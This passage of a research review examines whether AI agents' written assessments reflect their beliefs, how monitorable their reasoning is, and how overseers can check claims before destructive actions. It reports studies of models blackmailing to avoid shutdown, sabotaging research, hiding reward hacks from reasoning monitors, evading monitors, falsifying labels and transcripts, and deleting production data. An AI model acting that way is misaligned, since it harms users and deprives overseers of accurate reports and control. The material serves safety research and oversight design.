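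Four models played the same 50 episodes. Deb and Krishnan scored each model's costs on a scale where a simple rule that tops up the stock and ignores all warning signs scores 0, and a program that calculates exact probabilities from the signs the agent sees scores 1.

| Model | Problems named | Cost score | Out of stock in weeks with a diagnosed problem | Out of stock in weeks with an undiagnosed problem |
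|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models usually named a problem in the week it began, but two of them did worse than the rule that used none of the signs. The models ran out of stock more often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, probably because a problem bad enough to notice is also more likely to empty the shelves.

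The models made opposite kinds of mistakes. In one episode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It then ordered 80 units on top of 117 already in transit, when customers were buying about 20 a week. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed port congestion. It ran out of stock but ordered nothing by sea because it had 104 units on the way, even though those units were stuck behind the congestion.

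Claude's rationale correctly identified the congestion but missed its consequence, that the 104 units would not arrive in time. The grader gave credit for identifying the congestion, so part of this gap reflects an incomplete assessment rather than a failure to act on it. Some of the gap may also be due to missing information, since the reference program had the exact probability that each problem would persist, while the agents had only a description in words.

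### Splitting a bad choice into two losses

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, separate what an agent loses through ignorance from what it loses by misusing its beliefs. They start from regret, the difference in value between the best available act and the one the agent took. Since the agent may not know the state of the world, they average regret over the possible states, weighting each by how likely the agent thinks it is.

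This expected regret has two parts. The belief-action gap is the value the agent loses by not taking the act that looks best under its own belief. The value of perfect information is how much more it could expect to gain if it learned the true state before choosing. In symbols, let a be the act the agent took, V(s, b) the value of any act b in state s, and E the average over states according to the agent's belief:

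expected regret = E[max_b V(s, b)] − E[V(s, a)]

belief-action gap = max_b E[V(s, b)] − E[V(s, a)]

value of perfect information = E[max_b V(s, b)] − max_b E[V(s, b)]

E[max_b V(s, b)] is the expected value when the agent learns the state and then picks the best act for it, while max_b E[V(s, b)] is the highest expected value when it has to pick one act for all the states. Adding the last two lines cancels max_b E[V(s, b)] and leaves the expected regret.

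The invented numbers from the earlier storage volume example show how this works, with the agent's probabilities in brackets.

| Act | Only staging uses the volume (80%) | Production shares it (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | −50 | −9.2 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

If the agent deletes the volume, its belief-action gap is 0 − (−9.2) = 9.2. The value of perfect information is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The expected regret is the sum of the two, 10, and almost all of it comes from the agent ignoring its own doubts. If the agent leaves the volume alone, the gap is zero and the expected regret is 0.8.

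An act can be unsafe even when the belief-action gap is zero. An agent that is wrongly 99.9% sure that only staging uses the volume gives deletion an expected value of 0.95, so it deletes production data. Only a better observation would have helped.

### What reasoning changed in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. The agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At every step it was shown the whole grid but none of its earlier moves. They recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions and compared the agent's usual choices with the moves it made when it had to answer without reasoning.

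They estimated the agent's beliefs by asking it direct questions, such as whether there was a wall to its left, and by training probes. Probes are small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. These probes predicted the agent's position and whether it had the key or had opened the door. They then inferred from the agent's choices how much it valued each position, and combined those values with the probes' predictions.

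| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the agent's action was more consistent with the belief decoded from its activations, but that belief was less precise. In positions the probes had not been trained on, they identified the agent's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The agent could probably still tell where it was, since the grid was still in its prompt. The activations just before the move may contain more information about the move than about the map.

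The size of the improvement is uncertain. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. With four moves to choose from, the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of new choices before reasoning and 45.2% after. The better fit after reasoning could explain some of the fall in the gap.

Other work also suggests that reasoning helps models act on what they know. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) examined tasks that always required a tool. Sometimes a model correctly judged that it needed the tool but failed to act correctly, and sometimes it misjudged the need but acted correctly. The first mismatch was more common than the second by 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and by 1.96 points for the reasoning version.

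When models have to answer immediately, there can be a large gap between what they believe and what they do. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play repeated two-move games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, replying with only the letter of their move. They decoded each model's belief about the opponent from its activations. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to that belief.

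Writing that belief into the prompt greatly changed the models' moves but did not reliably raise their payoffs, so a written belief can influence an agent without improving its choices.

### The choice settles before the text announces it

To find out when the agent chose its move, Okcu and colleagues cut off its reasoning at many points and made it answer immediately. They did this for 1,276 decisions in 95 runs. They define commitment as the point after which the agent's preferred move never changes.

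The agent committed to a move at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning. In 753 decisions it also stated its final move explicitly, and its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The first half of the reasoning still mattered, because the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled.

These changes rarely followed a correction of the facts. During the reasoning, the team also asked the agent six questions about its position, covering nearby walls, the key and the door. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with an answer becoming right or wrong. In 161 changes the agent switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those all six answers stayed correct.

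In three cases the team chose as illustrations, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction but still moved in that direction. Similarly, some of the reservation agents described earlier reported two matching records and still cancelled one. In the wall cases, however, the agent was asked about the wall in separate runs, so it may not have considered the wall when it chose its move.

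How early a model decides seems to vary. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from activations whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they tried to reverse the decision by altering the activations, it changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model often went on to justify the new decision in its reasoning.

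*Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite for a model that reasoned about whether to intervene. Before the model began reasoning, a probe of its activations predicted its decision barely better than the prompt's text alone did. The decision became easy to read from the activations only at the end of the reasoning.

### What kind of text moves the action

Okcu and colleagues next gave the agent reasoning from a different position in the grid, where it had chosen a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the agent assigned an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the substituted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made. Swapping the reasoning in the file-lock task had a similar effect.

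Adding a single sentence could change the agent's move. The sentence told the agent to double-check, then named its second choice as the correct move. When the agent had given its first choice a probability below 70%, it always switched to the suggested move. When the probability was at least 95%, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the agent's first choice in only 9.6% of cases.

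The sentence added in these edits named a move, so they don't show that a factual entry in an assessment would have the same effect. In the file-lock task, changing only the statements about the locks had almost no effect. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models given a finished chain of reasoning tend to copy the answer written in it instead of retracing the steps. When the models wrote the reasoning themselves, the steps did matter. Their accuracy was 27% when the researchers stopped them after the third step and 56% when they completed the whole chain.

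Editing the activations had much less effect than editing the text. When Okcu and colleagues took a pattern associated with a particular move and added it to the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning, the agent switched to that move 3.6% of the time, the same as with a random pattern. Replacing those activations with ones from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

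They had chosen this spot because a probe could read from it how firmly the agent had decided, so being able to read something at one spot doesn't mean that editing it there will change the action. A stronger edit, or one in another place, might have worked. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reached a similar result. Probes could easily read from a model's activations whether it recognized a test, but editing a single layer barely changed its behavior.

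### Stating that a situation is real or a test

An older experiment, in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), had Claude Opus 4 state one belief about its situation before it acted. The model managed email at a fictional company and learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Anthropic told the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and asked it to consider which before continuing. Anthropic ran the experiment 500 times.

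| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Share of runs | Blackmail rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| This is a real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| This is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not given |

That is roughly 59 cases of blackmail in 107 runs against 21 in 324. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it is only a correlation. The model wrote both the statement and the blackmail, so something earlier in the run could have caused both. For example, the model might already have been leaning towards blackmail and written "this is real" as part of its justification. Anthropic warned that the stated reasoning may not reflect what produced the behavior. To test for an effect, researchers could insert each statement into otherwise identical reasoning and compare how often the model then chooses blackmail.

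*Thought Branches* (2025) later tested a related question by having models in a similar blackmail scenario repeatedly rewrite their reasoning without particular sentences. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision, although a reader might have taken them for the motive.

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, a kind of label in program code, more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used the hints 7.0% more in test-like tasks, and a smaller one 65.3% more. Because the researchers had trained this habit in, the result shows that models can act on signs of a test without mentioning them, but not how common this is.

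There is better evidence that a model's internal representation of being in a test affects its behavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card in which suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites earlier work in which similar edits changed how often models complied with harmful requests.

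The pattern in Anthropic's study may not hold for newer models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a scenario where it could secretly sabotage a research project. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. Twenty runs are too few to show a difference in either direction.

### Write the assessment before proposing an action

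*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) compares models that explain first with models that decide first, and points out that text written after a choice can't affect it. Acting first can also make an agent a worse judge of risk. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models often rated a risky action as less risky when they had just taken it than when they saw the same action without having taken it.

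The early commitment in the grid world makes the assessment harder to time. Writing it after the last lookup still makes sense, but an agent may settle on deleting long before it finishes reasoning and issues the delete command. An assessment written as part of the tool call, like the rationale in Deb and Krishnan's benchmark, comes after any such reasoning.

A developer could split the step into two turns. In the first, the program running the agent would show it the lookup results and ask only for the facts, unknowns and assumptions, with the delete tool switched off. In the second, the agent would work out what those entries permit and choose an action. The agent would still know its task from the start and might already lean towards deletion. Nobody appears to have compared this arrangement with the single step.

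### Change one fact and see whether the action changes

Developers can test whether an assessment influences an agent by saving the agent's state just before a consequential action, then rerunning the agent from that point with one entry in the assessment changed. They should also vary the evidence behind that entry, because an agent can act sensibly by reading the log and ignoring its assessment. The invented deletion rates below show how three kinds of agent might behave.

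| Host's list of services in the log | Entry in the assessment | Agent that follows its entry | Agent that follows the log | Agent that ignores both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging only | Staging only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Staging only | Staging and production | 10% | 88% | 91% |
| Staging and production | Staging only | 85% | 6% | 89% |
| Staging and production | Staging and production | 4% | 3% | 90% |

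An agent that ignores both its written entry and the log would appear safe in a test where only staging used the volume, and its assessment could still be accurate. An agent that follows its entry would be dangerous whenever the entry was wrong. When the entry and the log disagree, the best response is to query the host again, so testers should count new lookups as well as deletions.

The edit should change a fact and contain no recommendation, since a sentence such as "so it is safe to delete" could change the agent's decision by itself. Testers should then let the agent continue reasoning, because an agent told to answer immediately has no chance to notice a contradiction. They should also run a comparison that changes an entry irrelevant to the deletion, such as the volume's creation date. If this changes the deletion rate as much as editing the entry about production does, the agent is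 probably reacting to the edit itself rather than to the fact.

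## Does the assessment show what the agent takes to be true?

Models often omit from their written reasoning something that affected their choice, and they could do the same in an assessment. This is harder to test than accuracy. A developer can check "only staging uses this volume" against the host's records, but there is no record of what the agent believed when it wrote that line. Researchers therefore change something in a model's input, see whether its choice changes, and if it does, check whether the model mentions what they changed.

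### Planted cues

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) ran this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). They then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and gave other reasons for choosing it. This cue and a similar one, in which the user suggested an answer, lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The team read 426 explanations of answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

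In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues edited the model's reasoning instead of the question. Cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake often changed the answer on some tasks but had little effect on others. Where it had little effect, the model had probably not relied on its written reasoning. The experiments with swapped reasoning described earlier use the same approach.

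Two years later, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues planted hints in questions for newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

A developer could test an assessment in the same way. Suppose a tool result contains the comment "old volumes are safe to remove", and the agent deletes the volume in 60 of 100 runs with the comment and in 20 of 100 without it. The comment then accounts for at least 40 of the 60 deletions. If the agent cites the comment in its assessment in only 24 of those 60 runs, then at least 40 − 24 = 16 deletions depended on a comment that the agent left out. The developer needs the runs without the comment because an agent that would have deleted the volume anyway hides nothing by leaving the comment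 out.

The test can find only the influences that someone thought to plant. It also can't show that an omission is a lie, since a model may have no access to what affected its choice. Davies and Bearman (2026) add in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that no single test catches every kind of unfaithfulness. Cue tests check for reasons that a model makes up after settling on an answer. Others reword the reasoning to check whether its exact wording carries hidden information. No leading developer publishes a full set of such tests for its models.

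### Information that comes from tools

The early tests put the cue in the user's message, but an agent learns most of what it knows about a live system from tool results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared cues in the two places in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*. They asked 15 open-weight models for their views on debatable questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool result. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

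The team took the answers that matched the user's leaning and counted how often the model had written in its reasoning that it was tailoring its answer. This is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue, because a model can note a user's politics and then argue for the same side without acknowledging the connection. Every model acknowledged the tailoring less often when the evidence came from a tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also acknowledged it less often when it had to infer the leaning from raw material. Failure to recognize the leaning doesn't explain these gaps, since all 11 models the team checked could identify it more than 80% of the time.

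Gema and colleagues also tried a system prompt that told models to attribute relevant information to its source, much as the third column of the sample assessment does. The prompt narrowed the gap between user messages and tool results for only seven of the 15 models. For Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because the models became less open about the user's message, not more open about the tool result. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

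These were questions of opinion, and the models were adapting to a person's views, so the results may not carry over to facts about a storage volume. Some answers would also have matched the user's leaning by chance, although the team excluded cases where the model took a firm side without any cue. Still, even with a column for sources, an agent may cite a more respectable observation than the one that decided the matter.

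### Faithful to the model, or useful to the reader

An assessment that perfectly matches the agent's beliefs can still mislead an overseer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-14B, look for security flaws in code. They found some evidence that the model's stated reasoning reflected what drove its answers. Removing an internal pattern linked to spotting a vulnerability changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11.

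Three OpenAI models, which were given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, then graded these analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their majority verdict matched the human grade in 42% of cases, while grading every analysis "correct" would have matched it in 53%. Across this model and two larger ones, the graders identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one case, DeepSeek-14B attributed an overflow to null characters embedded in the text. All three graders accepted this explanation, but the functions involved stop at the first null character, so the overflow couldn't happen.

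In another experiment, Li and colleagues had a monitor pick out the answers that a planted hint from an authority had changed. It succeeded on a small set of cases, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer. The monitor's success therefore didn't show that the reasoning was faithful.

Faithfulness can also be measured by prediction. If an agent writes that it won't delete a volume that production uses, a reader should be able to predict what it will do with the next volume. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, showed other models an answer and asked them to predict the answer to a similar question, with and without the reasoning behind the first. The faithfulness score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

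(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the reasoning raises a reader's accuracy from 60% to 72%, the score is the 12-point gain divided by the 40 points possible, or 30%. The team trained three small models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, to reason more briefly, using several methods and length limits. The score fell in 11 of the 15 settings, mainly because the models' answers became less consistent. For example, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its reasoning gave glucose as the main factor. After one kind of training, its reasoning still did so for patients with borderline levels, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level. Its score on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

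The same training harmed monitorability much less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured this by whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a cue had changed the answer. A model can mention such an influence in one sentence. The result is mildly encouraging for using a short template, although very heavy compression reduced monitorability in some cases.

### Monitorability has declined

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced OpenAI's usual measure of monitorability. A model does a task, and a monitor answers a question about what it did. In some tests the monitor detects whether a change to the input affected the answer. In others it identifies which steps the model took to reach a solution, or predicts a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated. The score is roughly the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied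 by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and monitors that read everything also generally did worse. Most of the drop came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

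When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in the tests of destructive actions and in a set of health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, yet the chain of thought contained a rationale that looked independent of the opinion.

However, Astra's final answers to those health questions cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers also did better with Astra than with Sol overall, although OpenAI attributes some of that gain to flaws in the tests. So the text a model writes for a reader, which includes an assessment, can become more informative while its private reasoning becomes less so.

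When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that its findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the drop in monitorability also appeared in tests that gave the model no reason to hide anything. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on the content of the chain of thought, and it is still investigating the cause of the drop.

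According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and its system cards consistently record some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more capable models. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but judged its chain of thought still legible and informative. Google also found that Argon was no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling the content of its reasoning at the same length. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scores unusually high on this ability, according to Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, so the comparison offers limited reassurance.

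In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere asked developers to report monitorability and to consider it when deciding whether to release a model (TNW, 2026). OpenAI reported the decline but still released Astra. It has said it won't accept further losses beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned.

There is a good argument that chains of thought will stay useful where they matter most. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's alignment team accepts that they are often unfaithful, but says this happens mainly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need them. On hard tasks, the model has to reason in writing, so its reasoning should be informative. The argument applies well to an elaborate plan to deceive someone, but it is less reassuring about deleting the wrong volume, which takes a single command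 and very little thought.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported an accident in which training graded a model's reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task properly) was mistakenly applied to the model's written thoughts. The run was small and not part of any released model, according to the passage of Google's safety report that Cheng quotes.

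Over the run, the model's use of words related to reward hacking fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. An overseer who searched for those words would have wrongly concluded that the problem had more than halved. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the 126, so silent hacks roughly quadrupled. The penalty probably caused the model to mention its hacks less often, because the rate of mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning.

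The same could happen to any statement that a developer grades. A model can avoid a penalty for writing "I haven't checked whether production uses this volume" by running the check or by leaving out the sentence. Leaving it out is easier, and a grader that looks only at the text can't tell which the model did. A developer who wants agents to report unknowns must therefore never penalize reporting an unknown more than leaving it out, and should instead penalize acting without the check.

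### Ungraded reasoning and graded assessments

One response is to read the model's chain of thought without grading it or prescribing its format. Nobody rewards the model for making this text look good, so it has less reason to disguise anything there. The overseer also sees material that a template might leave out, such as a passing remark that a token came from an unrelated file. But Astra's monitorability fell even though OpenAI tried not to grade its reasoning, so leaving the text ungraded doesn't guarantee that it stays informative.

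A required assessment avoids that problem because the agent has to write something before it can act. The overseer can check each claim even if the reasoning behind it is unreadable or was never written down. For example, if the agent writes that only staging uses a volume, the overseer can check the host's records. A developer can also use the record of a false claim in training, as in the methods described earlier for rewarding accurate claims.

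The main objection is that grading may teach the agent to write statements that pass the check while its decision rests on something else. The agent could look up which services use the volume, report them correctly and delete the volume anyway, like the agent described earlier that ignores both its entry and the log. Li and colleagues give a related warning that developers may make explanations for users clearer or more persuasive but less faithful to how the model reached its answer.

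Grading the assessment could also affect the private chain of thought. The same network writes both, so habits rewarded in one may spread to the other. A developer could limit this by hiding the chain of thought from the grader, and could check a set of ungraded runs to see whether the chain of thought changes.

How much this matters depends on why the overseer wants the assessment. An overseer trying to prevent an accident like the one at PocketOS mostly needs to know whether production uses the volume, so a true statement is useful even if the agent didn't act on it. Catching an agent that is pursuing something its user didn't ask for requires knowing the agent's actual reasons, which a list of true facts about the volume may not reveal. The case for using a graded assessment is therefore much stronger when the concern is honest mistakes than when it is deliberate deception. Developers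 have good reason to keep both kinds of text because they fail in different ways.

### OpenAI's confessions

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reward honesty without giving the model an incentive to hide its faults. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), the model first completes its task. In response to a new message, it then writes a confession, a report in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A judge model grades the confession only for honesty, and the grade doesn't affect the reward for the task.

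Suppose a coding agent cheats to make a test pass, which earns 1 point. With a single reward that deducts 2 points for admitted cheating, hiding it earns 1 and admitting it earns −1, so training favors hiding it. With separate rewards, the agent keeps its 1 point either way, and earns another for an honest confession but nothing for a dishonest one. Admitting the cheating then earns more, provided that the judge can tell honest confessions from dishonest ones often enough. The method makes cheating easier to find but doesn't discourage it.

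The team trained GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in new situations that could lead it to make things up, break instructions, scheme or exploit a faulty reward. On average across these tests, it misbehaved and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of runs. Those runs include ones where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehavior that went unconfessed was higher. Training made its confessions only modestly more honest, because the model already confessed often when asked. Most of the missed confessions seemed to happen because the model hadn't realized it had done anything wrong.

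Asking every time seems important. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four open-weight models tools for reporting their own misbehavior to an AI or a human monitor. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it. When they had to use one of the tools at least once, the number of reports rose to about 87% of the number warranted, but some models then also reported harmless behavior. The models also tended to choose the monitor that seemed most lenient.

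Golchin and Wetter state that the models never reported high-severity misbehavior. However, in one of their own examples, the judge rated the misbehavior as high-severity and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported it as low-severity. The models may therefore be playing down some serious cases instead of hiding them completely. None of these models had received confession training for the study.

Asking the agent directly isn't always enough either. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When the evaluators asked about this afterwards, the model sometimes repeated its false claims or didn't correct them. OpenAI now lists confessions among the methods that might supplement or replace chain-of-thought monitoring.

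### Could an agent confess before it acts?

Honesty before a deletion would be more useful than a confession afterward, because it could save the database. But an assessment can change what the agent does, and therefore whether it earns the task reward. If an agent writes "I don't know whether production uses this volume", it may stop, or an overseer may block the deletion, and the agent then earns nothing for completing the task. If it writes "only staging uses this volume", the deletion goes ahead and usually turns out fine. When the assessment is also trained on the task reward, training will favor the sentence that lets the deletion go ahead.

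A developer could again separate the rewards, using the honesty reward to adjust only the words of the assessment and the task reward to adjust only the action. In Agent-BRACE, described earlier, the belief model instead earned part of its reward from winning the game. Separate rewards would remove the direct pressure to write a convenient assessment, but some indirect pressure would remain because the same network usually produces both the assessment and the action. The large penalties described earlier for destructive mistakes would also help, because they would make it worthwhile for the agent to stop and check.

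The judge would also find an assessment harder to grade than a confession. A confession is mostly about what the agent did, which the transcript records, but an assessment is about the world, and the transcript shows only whether the agent looked. The judge would therefore struggle with an agent that honestly believes something false, and the training would not correct the belief. The April agent probably held such a belief, so an honest assessment might have contained the same wrong guess.

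Developers could combine the two statements. The agent would write its assessment, act, and then say whether it had relied on anything the assessment left out. The honesty reward would apply only to that last answer. In training tasks with planted cues, developers could measure over repeated runs how often each cue changed the action, and check whether the agent admitted relying on it about as often. Nobody appears to have tried this. It would at least let developers estimate how often assessments omit the real reason, which they can't do from the assessments alone.

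## How could an overseer check an assessment before the action goes ahead?

An overseer can check much of an assessment without knowing whether the agent believes it. Before the PocketOS deletion, a few read-only queries could have shown that production was using the volume. An assessment that never raises such a question is harder to deal with, because programs and reviewers are both bad at noticing what is missing.

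### The PocketOS sample, line by line

Crane published the command that deleted the data. It contained the instruction `volumeDelete` and a volume's identifier but named no environment, so an overseer who saw only the command couldn't have told whether it applied to staging or production. The sample assessment gives the overseer more to check.

| Entry in the sample | Evidence cited | How to check it | What the check should trigger |
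|---|---|---|---|
| The staging service cannot log in. | The service's log | A program finds the error in the log and tries the login again. | If the login now works, cancel the deletion. |
| The staging configuration names this volume. | The configuration file | A program compares the identifier in the file with the one in the command. | If they differ, block the command. |
| The user has not asked for any deletion. | The user's request | A second model or a person reads the request. | If the entry is true, ask the user. |
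| Does production also use this volume? | None | A program asks the host about the volume in the production environment. | If the answer is yes, or the query fails, block the command. |
| Does a copy of the data exist outside the volume? | None | A program lists the backups, and a person finds out where the host keeps them. | If there is no separate copy, make one first. |
| The token can change only staging. | None | A program checks what kind of token it is. | If the token reaches further, refuse it and ask the user for a narrower one. |
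| The deletion cannot be undone. | The host's documentation | A program looks up the call in a list that a person maintains. | If the entry is true, or the call isn't listed, require a person's approval. |

Programs can do most of this checking. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* provides queries that list a project's volumes, inspect a volume in a particular environment and list a volume's backups. According to Railway's *Public API*, a project token works in only one environment, so a program could accept a staging project token and refuse any other token. The April token was an account token, which Abdelwahab says gave access to everything in the account.

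In April, the backup query could have misled an overseer by returning several backups, all of which the deletion would have removed along with the volume. Railway also kept offsite copies in case of disaster, but Crane believed that the newest usable backup was three months old. Only someone at Railway could have told the overseer which backups would survive the deletion.

A program also can't judge whether a request to fix a staging login authorizes deleting a volume. That takes a reader.

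### Matching claims to the log, and looking again

The simplest check compares each cited observation with the tool log, the record of every call and its result. A program can confirm that the agent opened the configuration file and that the file contained the identifier in the delete command, but not that the agent drew the right conclusion, as the mislabelled test database in the Lemos case shows. The overseer must keep the log where the agent can't alter it, since *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

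An observation in the log may also be out of date, so the overseer should repeat important lookups just before the action. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code does something similar. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, such as `git reset --hard`, it gives the current state of the repository to the model that reviews commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

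Documentation also goes out of date. Railway warned that deleting a volume through the API was permanent, but this was no longer true by 1 May, a week after the accident, when Railway (2026) announced the 48-hour undo period. An overseer who relied on the old warning would only be too careful, but if a host removed an undo period, outdated documentation could lead an overseer to approve a deletion that can't be undone.

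Repeating every check before every call would be wasteful. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system that reuses a completed review only while the evidence behind it remains unchanged. Even after a fresh lookup, someone could connect production to the volume shortly before the deletion. A host could guard against this by accepting the deletion only if the volume's connections still match those in the lookup.

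### Claims that need typed evidence: OntoAct

An overseer can also keep a list of preconditions, the things that must be true before a certain type of action. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores such lists in a form a program can check. It uses an ontology, a fixed vocabulary for the types of things in a setting, the relations between them and the readings an agent can take. A language model proposes general rules based on old records. A program without a language model then rejects any rule that doesn't fit the vocabulary or doesn't cite a source, and applies further tests to the rest depending on the type of rule.

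In one example, a factory machine stopped because the storage unit supplying it was empty and no material was arriving. The system turns this record into a general rule about machines and the storage units that supply them. When another machine stops, the model can propose the same explanation. The program accepts the proposal for checking only if it keeps both of the rule's conditions and there is evidence that the storage unit it names supplies that machine. The program then marks each condition as supported, contradicted or unknown.

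| Stock in storage | Incoming material | Status of the explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not checked | Open | Inspect the incoming supply |
| 0 | None | Confirmed | Check the proposed refill |
| 0 | Arriving | Refuted | Look for another explanation |
| 5 | Not checked | Refuted | Look for another explanation |
| Not checked | Not checked | Open | Take a reading |

A confirmed explanation supports only the repair named in the rule. The agent can refill this storage, but it can't use the explanation to justify replacing the storage or refilling a different one. The program also checks the readings again before the repair, so an earlier confirmation isn't enough if a reading has since become unknown. The agent doesn't need a confirmed explanation to inspect something.

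Lee and colleagues tested OntoAct on hidden faults in a simulated factory, using GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off. The agent had old maintenance records and a limited number of turns. The strongest competing method, IfR, learns rules in ordinary language, but no program enforces them.

| Factory size | Cases | Repaired with OntoAct | Repaired with IfR | Failed repairs per case, OntoAct | Failed repairs per case, IfR |
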